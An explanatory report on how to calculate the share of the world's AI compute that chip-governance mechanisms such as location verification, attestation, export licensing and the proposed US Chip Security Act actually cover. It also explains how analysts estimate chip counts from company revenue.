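# Measuring what share of the world's AI compute governance mechanisms cover

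## What a coverage figure measures and the chip terms it needs

Many proposals for governing AI target the specialised chips that advanced AI systems run on. A government might require each chip to report its location, or the parties to a treaty might send inspectors to the buildings that house the chips. No such mechanism reaches every chip in the world, because some chips predate it, some come from makers outside the rule, and some are in places inspectors haven't checked. A *coverage figure* is the share of AI compute (computing capacity for AI) that a mechanism reaches. It equals the covered quantity divided by the total, with both in the same unit.

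A coverage figure can change a lot depending on whether it counts chips or computing speed. A set of chips can make up about an eighth of the world's AI chips but about a third of their total computing speed if the chips in it are, on average, 3.5 times as fast as the rest. Speed per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from the research organisation Epoch AI. At that pace, a 3.5-fold gap opens in less than three years. The overview also includes a real but milder example. The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips but more than 66% of the computing capacity. A mechanism on every Nvidia chip and no others could therefore correctly be described as covering either about half of those chips or about two thirds of their capacity.

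### The coverage formula

Write *D* for the set of all chips that count, *K* for the chips in *D* that the mechanism covers, and *w* for the weight that the chosen measure gives a chip. Then:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i \in K} w_i}{\sum_{i \in D} w_i}$$

If the measure is the number of chips, every *w* is 1 and *C* is the fraction of chips covered. If the measure is speed, *w* is the chip's operations per second, and if it is memory, *w* is the chip's gigabytes. The lower sum is the *denominator*, and defining it requires both a measure and a rule for which chips belong in *D*. The rule also applies to the upper sum, so a chip outside *D* can't count as covered, even if someone monitors it closely.

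A hypothetical world has three chips: an older data-centre chip, a newer one, and a gaming card. Only the newer data-centre chip has the mechanism.

| Measure | Older chip | Newer chip (covered) | Gaming card | *C*, all three chips | *C*, without the gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 = 33% | 1/2 = 50% |
| Speed (arbitrary units) | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5/8 = 63% | 5/7 = 71% |
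| Memory (GB) | 120 | 160 | 40 | 160/320 = 50% | 160/280 = 57% |

*C* ranges from 33% to 71%, even though the newer chip and its mechanism are the same in every cell. Dropping the gaming card raises all three figures, so an official could drop it to get a flattering number. Dropping it might also be right if gaming cards are no use for whatever the mechanism is meant to catch, but the table doesn't include the facts about gaming cards needed to judge that.

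How far a weighted figure departs from the head count depends on a single ratio. Let *N* be the coverage figure by number of chips, and *r* the average weight of a covered chip divided by the average weight of an uncovered one. Then:

$$\frac{C}{1-C} = r \cdot \frac{N}{1-N}$$

If *N* is one eighth and *r* is 3.5, the right-hand side is 3.5 × 1/7, or one half, so *C* is one third. Solving the equation for *r* with the Nvidia numbers gives about 2, which means the average Nvidia chip in Epoch AI's count is roughly twice as fast as the average chip from the other four designers. When *r* is 1, both measures give the same coverage figure. Mechanisms that arrive with new chips tend to have an *r* well above 1 for speed, so counting chips will usually give them lower coverage figures than weighting by speed does.

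The *uncovered remainder* is everything in *D* that is not in *K*. It should be stated both as a share, 1 − *C*, and as an absolute amount. In the three-chip world, it is 3 of the 8 units of speed. Leaving the gaming card out of *D* reduces the remainder to 2 units on paper, even though the card still exists.

### The hardware

An *accelerator* is a chip built for the matrix arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) are the best known, and others include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. This is one reason they think regulators could target these chips with little effect on anything else.

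An accelerator's speed is usually measured in *FLOP/s*, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. The rate depends on *precision*, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the rate, and the common formats in AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. A speed quoted without a precision is therefore ambiguous by a factor of two or more. From here on, FLOP/s means the manufacturer's peak rate for dense 8-bit arithmetic unless labeled otherwise. "Dense" means that the chip performs every multiplication, including those by zero.

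Because raw FLOP/s figures run to fifteen digits or more, analysts often convert them into *H100-equivalents* (H100e). A chip's value in H100e is its peak 8-bit rate divided by that of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, a Google TPUv7 is worth about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them come to about 2.3 million. Epoch AI describes the unit as an imperfect proxy because it is based on paper specifications. Still, H100e totals reflect changes in chip performance, which a count of chips misses. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the supplier Broadcom raised its TPU shipments by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their computing capacity doubled to 2 million H100e.

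*High-bandwidth memory* (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. It is measured by its capacity in gigabytes and its bandwidth, the rate at which data moves in and out, in terabytes per second. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 GB and 3.35 TB/s for the H100, and 180 GB and 8 TB/s for Nvidia's later B200.

No single accelerator can train a leading model, so the links between chips matter too. A *scale-up interconnect*, such as Nvidia's NVLink or Google's ICI, joins a group of chips so tightly that they work almost as one. A slower *scale-out network* joins those groups into a cluster. In Nvidia's GB200 system, 72 chips share one NVLink group at 900 gigabytes a second. SemiAnalysis gives the newer B300 a scale-out rate of 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second, a ninth as much. O'Gara and colleagues treat fast communication between accelerators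 as a key requirement for training state-of-the-art systems, and therefore as a possible point of control, where a mechanism could cap how many chips can join together.

Designers release accelerators in *generations*. Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) took over from the A100 during 2023, and Blackwell (the B200 and B300) took over from Hopper during 2025. When Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the B300 alone made up most of the computing capacity Nvidia was selling. Older chips stay in use after new ones arrive, though. IFP, a Washington think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips in December 2025. Epoch AI estimates that, for leading chips since 2017, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. A mechanism that exists only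 in new chips therefore doesn't cover several years' worth of older chips that are still useful.

The last two terms describe what the chips do. *Training* is the computation that produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers on large amounts of data. *Inference* is running the finished model for its users. The same chip can often do both, but inference depends more on memory and on links between chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) considers these alongside FLOP/s when comparing hardware. The choice of measure affects estimates of total capacity. In Epoch AI's data, capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through long tasks by itself, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

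### Who needs the figure

A legislator weighing a mandate on new chips wants to know how much it would reach, and how soon. The US Congress is considering one such mandate, the Chip Security Act. It is one of three chip-security bills that senators may add to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, has backed a slate of chip measures for that bill, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December. The amendment text that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would give the government a year from enactment to require a security mechanism on every "covered integrated circuit product" that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country.

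Counting every product that text calls "covered" would overstate *C*. The Senate bill, as it came before the U.S. Congress in 2025, defines covered products by export-control class, so an advanced chip in a Texas data centre is a covered product even though the mandate doesn't apply to it. Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. If future sales follow the same pattern, a mandate on exports could reach every chip lawfully sold abroad and still cover less than 28% of the world's new compute. Exports are a sensible denominator for a legislator who wants to stop smuggling, but not for one who sees the bill as a first step towards worldwide oversight.

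A treaty verifier has a harder job because old chips matter as much as new ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes the task as locating AI chips at a starting date and then ensuring they stay monitored. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie and colleagues (2025) expect that an international body would keep a register of all powerful AI chips, and they worry about rogue actors who stockpile consumer GPUs or chips without the hardware mechanism.

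How far along would such a register be today? Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, draw on Epoch AI's data for a world total of 20.2 million chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of these to an owning company, which is 78%, but have identified the facilities that house only 15%. So a mechanism that depends on knowing the owner and one that depends on knowing the building start from very different places. (The 20.2 million are probably H100-equivalents and not physical chips. China's part of the total, 1.12 million, is 5.5% of it, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5% of cumulative computing *power*.)

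The amount of compute left uncovered also matters more to a verifier than the percentage covered. One per cent of 20.2 million H100e is about 200,000. O'Gara and colleagues give "more than 100,000 H100s" as the typical scale of a frontier training effort in early 2025, so a regime with 99% coverage could still miss enough hardware for one, if someone gathered it in one place. Some proposals are far stricter, and one draft agreement in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey would start monitoring at 16 H100s.

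An export-control agency, such as the US Bureau of Industry and Security, needs leads. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, interviewed by Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, argued that location checks would help by flagging chips that are not where they should be. A worldwide coverage figure is nearly useless for this. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total compute but only some 3% of the world's. A mechanism could therefore cover 97% of world compute and still miss every smuggled chip. Because smugglers choose which chips to divert, those chips are likely to be in the gaps in coverage.

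A coverage figure also depends on its date. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a fixed set of chips that made up 30% of the total one December would make up 9% the next. The governed share of AI compute is therefore defined only for a particular mechanism, date and purpose.

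### The steps of the calculation

1. State the decision that the figure is meant to inform.
2. Name the mechanism and the level at which a chip counts as covered: capable of it, switched on, checked, or enforced.
3. Fix a date. Choose between the *stock*, meaning all chips in existence at that date, and *sales*, meaning the chips added over a period.
4. Write down the rule for which chips belong in the denominator, including what happens to gaming cards and to chips that can't join a large cluster.
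5. Build the inventory. For each chip model, estimate how many exist, with a low and a high value.
6. Choose the measure and find each model's weight under it.
7. Mark the covered chips. This will often be part of a model's total and not all of it, since a rule may bind a chip in one country and leave its twin in another alone.
8. Multiply numbers by weights, add up the covered chips and the whole inventory, and divide.
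9. Report the uncovered remainder next to the result, as a share and as an amount.
10. Repeat with the low and high counts and with any other measure that a reasonable critic might prefer.
11. Repeat at later dates under the same rules, so that a change in the figure comes from the chips and not from the bookkeeping.

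## Deciding which chips count as covered

The numerator of the coverage formula adds up covered chips, but "covered" can mean several things. An analyst who says that location verification covers an H100 may mean that the chip can report its location, that it does report it, that someone reads the reports, or that a wrong answer has consequences. For the same chips, the first meaning can give a coverage figure many times larger than the last.

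### Four levels of coverage

Each level applies to one mechanism on one date:

- A chip is *capable* if its hardware has every feature the mechanism needs. It may still need a software or firmware update.
- A chip is *switched on* if it is capable and the feature is running and producing reports.
- A chip is *checked* if it is switched on and someone independent of the owner compares its reports with what the rule allows, or has a known chance of doing so within a stated period.
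- A chip is *enforced* if it is checked and a named body can impose a consequence for a breach, such as a fine, a lost licence or a refusal to sell the owner more chips.

Every enforced chip is also checked, every checked chip is switched on, and so on, which means the number can only fall or stay level along the list. If *N* chips exist and *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the shares that pass each test after passing the ones before it, then:

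$$K_{\text{enforced}} = N \cdot p_1 \cdot p_2 \cdot p_3 \cdot p_4$$

Take a country with a million H100s that adopts software to verify their location. The chip needs a cryptographic key of its own, so that a reply provably comes from that chip and no other. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes such keys, which Nvidia fuses into the H100 at manufacture, so all million chips are capable. The other shares in this table are invented:

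| Level | Share that passes | Chips | Coverage figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 100% | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| Switched on | 30% | 300,000 | 30% |
| Checked | 40% | 120,000 | 12% |
| Enforced | 75% | 90,000 | 9% |

Coverage could truthfully be reported as 100% or as 9%, depending on which chips are counted. The more useful figure depends on the decision. Someone planning what a government could turn on in an emergency needs the figure for capable chips, because the missing steps are software and staff. A treaty verifier can rely only on figures for chips at the checked level or above.

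Far fewer chips may be checked than have a mechanism switched on, because checking takes people. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as extremely resource-constrained. Random sampling reduces the number of visits needed. If inspectors visit a random tenth of all sites each year, every chip has a known chance of a visit, and all of them can count as checked as long as the 10% rate appears next to the figure. If the inspectors publish a fixed list of sites, only the chips at those sites count.

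Some mechanisms are purely legal and need nothing from the chip. Every chip then counts as capable, so the "capable" level doesn't distinguish between chips, and a chip is "switched on" if the rule is in force and applies to it. This coverage can end overnight without any change to the hardware. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, included reporting requirements for clusters with fast networking and more than 10²⁰ operations per second (about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit rate). Those clusters stopped being covered in January 2025, when a new executive order revoked it.

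### What each mechanism needs from a chip

A mechanism can cover chips already in use only if they have the hardware it needs. For example, software can use a key already built into a chip but can't add one. Ansari's paper sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness, and the last column below shows its grades for the main kinds.

| Mechanism | What the chip needs | Can it reach chips already sold? | Ansari's grade |
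|---|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | A key and software to answer signed queries | Yes, if the chip has a key | Near-term; hardware versions with strong tamper resistance require R&D |
| Attestation of identity and firmware | Fused keys and a verified start-up process | Yes, if the chip has both | Near-term on existing commercial features; requires R&D against determined adversaries |
| Attestation of workloads | The same, plus protected execution across many chips | Only in part | Requires R&D |
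| Usage metering | Counters and a trustworthy way to report them | Existing counters, yes; secure meters, no | Requires R&D |
| Limits on interconnection | Links that work at full speed only with approved partners | No, though a limit on cluster size can apply from outside | Speculative on the chip; near-term from outside |
| Export licensing | Nothing | Yes, if the rule reaches later transfers | Currently deployable |

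*Location by signal delay* relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with its key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. If the round trip takes *t* seconds and *c* is the speed of light, the distance *d* between them satisfies:

$$d \le \frac{c \, t}{2}$$

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because congestion or an indirect cable route can also cause delay. The method therefore needs servers fairly near the chips. Brass and Aarne, whose analysis Ansari draws on, estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. They think a software-only version is feasible on chips in the near future.

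*Attestation* is a signed statement from the chip about itself. On the H100, a verified start-up process accepts only firmware with a valid signature, and the chip can then produce a report that a protected area of the host computer's processor verifies. Together these establish which chip is responding and what firmware it runs, but establishing what it is computing is much harder. Ansari reported in April 2026 that Nvidia's protected mode didn't yet support workloads spread over several GPUs, although Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would. Since a frontier training run uses thousands of chips, an H100 can be capable for attestation of its identity but not of its training run. An inventory therefore needs separate entries for the two kinds of attestation.

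*Usage metering* counts the operations a chip performs, so that an inspector can compare them with a declared or licensed amount. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses, power and traffic over its links, and new firmware could adapt them for this. Ansari considers this the weakest of three designs because Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and thinks it suits domestic rules where cloud providers cooperate. The second design spreads some 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. The third puts a separate processor beside the AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure, to monitor everything that goes in and out. The second and third designs need new hardware, which Aarne and colleagues, cited by Ansari, estimate would take 18 months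 to 4 years to develop and 4 more years to become widespread. On that estimate, work that began today would produce broad coverage between 2032 and 2034.

*Limits on interconnection* would let a chip communicate at full speed only with an approved group of other chips. One proposal, which grew out of a BIS request for comment, would keep traffic with chips outside the group below 1 gigabyte a second, a hundredth of the B300's scale-out rate. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between components. This could also show which chips are working together. No existing chip has such a limit built in, so the number of capable chips is zero.

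*Export licensing* is the most established of the five and doesn't require the chip to do anything, but it mostly applies at the time of sale. Ansari points out that US controls rely on someone being able to verify where a chip goes afterwards and who uses it, but provide no way to do so. Licensing therefore scores high at the switched-on level and much lower at the checked level.

Ansari's full list has seven mechanisms for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, graded by technical readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or production systems. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack a working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built. Where the literature disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious grade. Six mechanisms appear under two grades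 because their easy and hard versions are graded differently, so the summary table has 26 entries: 8 currently deployable, 7 near-term, 8 that require R&D and 3 speculative.

The eight deployable entries are cloud billing records, classification of workloads from power and network data, electricity monitoring, analysis of trade data, physical inspection, cloud providers' control over access, export controls, and reporting rules for large training runs. None of them needs a new feature in the chip, so all eight can apply to chips of any age. Law, access and staff limit their coverage. The entries that require R&D mostly depend on secure functions in or beside the chip, so their coverage today is close to zero at every level, whatever share of the world's chips a future mandate might reach. Ansari finds that several of these, including secure metering and proof of how a model was trained, are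 among those a treaty would need most.

### What is in force in late 2026

The US Chip Security Act, which has not yet passed, would be the first law to require a location mechanism for AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that Tim Scott had been the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed to be added to the annual defence bill, and that Congress expected to release that bill within days. Until the Act passes and the Commerce Department writes the requirement, it covers no chips at any level.

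The Act defines covered products using the export control classes. The main classes for advanced AI hardware are 3A090, for chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. Performance thresholds determine what falls into each class, regardless of the maker, so a Google TPU above the threshold is included along with an Nvidia GPU. If the government moves a threshold, the set of covered products changes that day, which can look like progress or decline in a coverage series even though the chips haven't changed. The draft also excludes consumer hardware and small devices that run AI outside data centres, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

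A covered chip may not have to do anything itself. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee text, which defines a "chip security mechanism" as a software, firmware, hardware or physical measure. Its examples include periodic on-site audits or inventories. Rehman counts about four options, any one of which is enough, and the Commerce Department chooses. If it chose audits, an old chip with no key could comply as easily as a new one, but if it chose signal-delay checks, chips without keys would fail at the first level.

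The duty also attaches to a transaction and not to a chip model. An H100 that someone exports after the requirement begins would be covered, while an identical one shipped the year before would stay outside until its owner re-exported or transferred it. So an inventory that lists only models and totals isn't detailed enough to estimate the Act's coverage. It needs shipment dates and destinations too. (How quickly new shipments would outweigh old ones is a separate calculation.)

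Nvidia already offers location software called Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as a free, open-source service that lets customers map their GPUs, monitor their health and verify their integrity cryptographically. According to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026), the tool assesses location from server telemetry and communication delays. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) based outside the United States to use the tool, so that they can prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits.

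The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, by Nvidia's count. That is about 1% of the roughly 10 million AI chips that Nvidia had shipped by late 2025, according to Epoch AI, and a smaller share of the chips that exist now. The figure counts only chips on which the tool is switched on. The share capable of running it must be far higher, and the share checked depends on how many of those records BIS has audited. Nvidia's announcement gives no breakdown by chip generation, so nobody outside the company can convert the count into computing speed, which would be very different for 100,000 H100s than for 100,000 B300s. Still, the tool is evidence that the "near-term" grade Ansari gave software location checks in April is already out of date where the customer cooperates.

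A legal rule also covers rented computing. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that since 19 November 2026 a data centre outside the United States has needed a US licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that were already over the limit have until 17 February 2027. If the points are the usual unit in US export rules (a chip's peak trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation), an H100 counts for about 15,800 and the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The same rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a raised risk of diversion.

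The remote-access limit poses an unusual accounting problem because it depends on who is using the chip. If a data centre rents half its capacity to a Chinese company and half to a local one, an analyst could count half of the chips as covered, or all of them because the licence binds the operator. Counting half fits a coverage figure better, since the rule doesn't limit what the local customer does, but either method is workable if analysts use it consistently across estimates.

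### The argument over feasibility

The chip industry's main complaint about the Act is that location technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations have also argued that the technology needs to be validated at a global scale before any law requires it. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls this a Catch-22 because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the validation.

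Supporters of location verification can point to prototypes that, according to the CAIS Action Fund, already run on H100s. The Fund also says Nvidia has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Dorsey's Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), also cites a demonstration on H100s, and argues that the United States otherwise has no idea where its most important chips go. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the House bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had said in technical discussions that of course they could verify chips' locations. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

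Supporters have the stronger argument on capability, because a tool that runs on more than 100,000 GPUs is hard to call untested. But the industry is reasonable to be cautious about whether the method would work on millions of chips whose owners would rather not take part. The Act wouldn't depend on the method, because the Commerce Department could use audits instead. Audits would weaken coverage at the checked level, though, since inspections need a lot of labour and can't monitor continuously, and BIS is short of staff.

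In 2025 Nvidia publicly objected to putting enforcement inside the chip. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quotes the company's statement that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", on the grounds that these would give hackers a way in. Ansari describes one such design, offline licensing, which would cut a GPU to 1% of its performance when its licence ran out. A chip can report its location without any such feature. CSIS reads the draft bill as avoiding mandatory kill switches, prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process, and leaving performance throttling to a later study. A chip could therefore reach the enforced level under the Act through fines and refused licences, without a built-in off-switch.

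Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that Bloomberg sees the November programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Some of Nvidia's partners have more practical worries. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced a new layer of compliance, though he would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. Rehman criticises the bill because he wants it to be stricter, with shorter deadlines and inspections at random or very short notice.

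### Which rules can reach which chips

A mechanism that works perfectly still covers only the chips that somebody has the authority to put it on. Epoch AI's import estimates of October 2026, which put 72% of AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, leave about 18% for all other countries. These shares set ceilings:

- A US law on chips within US territory could cover at most 72%.
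- A US rule on exports could cover at most 28%, less whatever part of China's 10% consists of Chinese-made chips.
- An agreement under which the United States and China each opened their own data centres to inspection could cover at most 82%.

The last number is the most encouraging for treaty supporters, because a treaty between two countries could cover most of the world's compute. All three numbers assume that the chips are still in the countries where Epoch AI listed them.

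A rule can apply to a chip because of where it is, who owns it, who uses it or who designed it, and these may involve different governments. A chip in Malaysia may belong to a Singaporean company, serve a Chinese customer and come from a Californian designer. Malaysian law applies to it because of the building it is in, US export law because of its origin, the remote-access limit because of the customer, and Nvidia's new requirement because of the owner's contract. Counting chips by owner can also give different results from counting them by location. Chinese companies own about 5% of the total, roughly half of China's share by location, although Epoch AI's two estimates use different methods, which may explain part of the gap.

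The next table shows how the Act and the two newest measures apply to five chips, assuming that the Act has passed and its requirement has begun.

| Chip | Chip Security Act | Remote-access limit | Nvidia's software requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU in Texas, owned by a US cloud company | No | No | No |
| Nvidia GPU newly shipped to a Malaysian neocloud with local customers | Yes | No | Yes |
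| The same GPU, rented to a large China-based company | Yes | Yes, above the limit | Yes |
| Nvidia GPU already in Malaysia, in a manufacturer's own data centre | Only if someone transfers it | No | No |
| Huawei chip in China | No | No | No |

The GPU in Texas and the Huawei chip have identical rows in the table for different reasons. US lawmakers could apply a location rule to the Texas chip but have chosen to target exports, while no US rule of this kind can reach the Huawei chip without China's agreement. The uncovered share is more informative if it separates these two groups, because ordinary legislation could shrink the first, while shrinking the second would require diplomacy.

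The Malaysian neocloud's GPU raises a different issue, since two or three measures cover it at once. When a figure combines mechanisms, each chip should count only once. For two sets of covered chips *A* and *B*, under any measure:

$$w(A \cup B) = w(A) + w(B) - w(A \cap B)$$

Suppose the Act covered 15% of world compute, Nvidia's requirement covered 4%, and every chip in the 4% was also in the 15%. Together they would cover 15%, but adding the two figures would give 19%. Nvidia's requirement might still be worth having, because it could move some of those chips from the "switched on" level to the "checked" level. A coverage figure shows that gain only if it states which level it measures.

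## Estimating how many AI chips exist

The denominator of a coverage figure depends on how many AI chips exist, but chip companies report their revenue every quarter and seldom say how many chips they sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, last updated on 24 November 2026, mostly estimates the number of chips from revenue. It includes Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, a chip designer in Beijing.

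### From revenue to chips

For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from the company's revenue from AI hardware, splits it by chip model, and divides each part by that model's average price. If *R* is the hardware revenue in a quarter, *s* the share of it that a model brought in, and *p* the model's average price, the number of chips sold is:

$$n = \frac{R \cdot s}{p}$$

Nvidia's accounts supply most of *R*. The company reports revenue for its Data Center division and splits it into Compute and Networking. Epoch AI uses Compute, which has been 80–85% of the division's revenue in recent years, and subtracts 1–4% for software and cloud services. Finding *s* is harder because Nvidia doesn't regularly break down its sales by model. Epoch AI estimates the shares from what executives tell investors. Prices come from press reports and analysts.

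The quarter that ended in April 2025 is a good example because Nvidia was selling three kinds of chip at very different prices. It sold $4.6 billion of the H20, a much slower chip that it made for China to comply with US export rules. That was about 13% of Compute revenue, which implies a total of about $35.4 billion. Taking off 3% for software and cloud leaves $34.3 billion. Blackwell chips brought in nearly 70% of that, or $24.0 billion, and the remaining $5.7 billion came from the H100 and H200. Dividing by Epoch AI's price ranges gives:

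| Chip | Revenue | Price range | Middle price | Chips at middle price | Chips across price range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | $24.0 billion | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 | 645,000 | 571,000–727,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.7 billion | $22,000–30,000 | $25,700 | 222,000 | 190,000–259,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $10,000–13,000 | $11,400 | 404,000 | 354,000–460,000 |
| Total | $34.3 billion | | | 1.27 million | 1.12–1.45 million |

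(The middle price is the geometric mean, the square root of the low price times the high one.)

The H20 brought in 13% of the revenue but made up 32% of the chips. A mistake in the revenue split can therefore change the count even if every price is right. Moving $1 billion of revenue from Blackwell to the H20 would add about 61,000 chips to the estimate.

The range in the bottom row assumes that all three prices are wrong in the same direction, and it ignores errors in the split. Epoch AI addresses both problems with a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws each uncertain input at random from its range, repeats the calculation many times, and reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters, so Epoch AI then converts them to calendar quarters by assuming that sales were steady within each fiscal quarter.

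Epoch AI widened its price ranges partly because Nvidia sells some of its chips inside complete servers. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s sells for 38% more than the chips alone, so dividing server revenue by the price of a bare chip overcounts the chips. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers, however, so Epoch AI thinks the markup in Nvidia's revenue is much smaller than 38%.

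### The check against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October of that year. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. These errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, which is 6.84 million in the model and 7 million in Nvidia's count. The model's total for computing power is about 7% too low, because each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e.

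Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs. Each Blackwell package contains two dies (separate pieces of silicon), and Nvidia counted each die as a GPU. Nvidia explained this in small print on the slide and applied the same rule to Rubin, the next generation. An analyst who missed the small print would count twice as many Blackwell chips as exist and, by giving each one the speed of a whole package, would also double the estimate of their total computing power. An inventory should count packages and convert any company figure that counts dies.

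Rounding doesn't explain the gap for Blackwell. The model's 2.54 million packages contain about 5.1 million dies, and a chief executive would be more likely to round that down to 5 million than up to 6 million. Epoch AI suggests that it may have:

- credited too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell
- missed sales of cheaper versions, since it prices every Blackwell chip as part of Nvidia's larger GB200 and GB300 systems
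- set its Blackwell prices slightly too high in general.

Revenue assigned to the wrong chip generation could explain only about half of the gap. The model's 300,000 extra Hopper chips, at about $28,000 each, account for $8.4 billion in revenue. At $39,000 per Blackwell chip, that revenue would cover about 215,000 of the 460,000 missing Blackwell chips. Allowing for cheaper Blackwell versions would change the estimated chip count more than the estimated computing power, because the cheapest version, the B100, is also slower.

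The close match on Hopper is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because Epoch AI had already adjusted its Hopper prices with Huang's count in mind. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, it found a coding error in January 2026 that had made prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended. Fixing the error pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which left the total almost unchanged. Blackwell is a better test because Epoch AI left that gap unresolved. An error of 15% is respectable for a method that relies on reported prices, and is a reasonable guide to how wrong the Nvidia estimates might be in a quarter with no disclosure.

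### Weaker evidence for the other makers

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom and doesn't say how many. Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's revenue from AI chips, which was about $20 billion in its 2025 financial year. Around 65% of that came from custom accelerators, and Google probably accounted for about 90% of those, or roughly $12 billion. There was no market price to divide by, because Google was the only customer. Epoch AI therefore estimates what a TPU costs to make, by adding up the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, and then allows for Broadcom's profit margin:

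$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{production cost}}{1 - \text{margin}}$$

Epoch AI's range for the margin is 50% to 65%. A TPU that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at a 65% margin, so the same revenue would mean 43% more chips at the lower margin. The mix of TPU models is also uncertain, and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts to estimate it. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions about mix and margins in January 2026, its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5%, while its estimate of their computing capacity rose by 36%.

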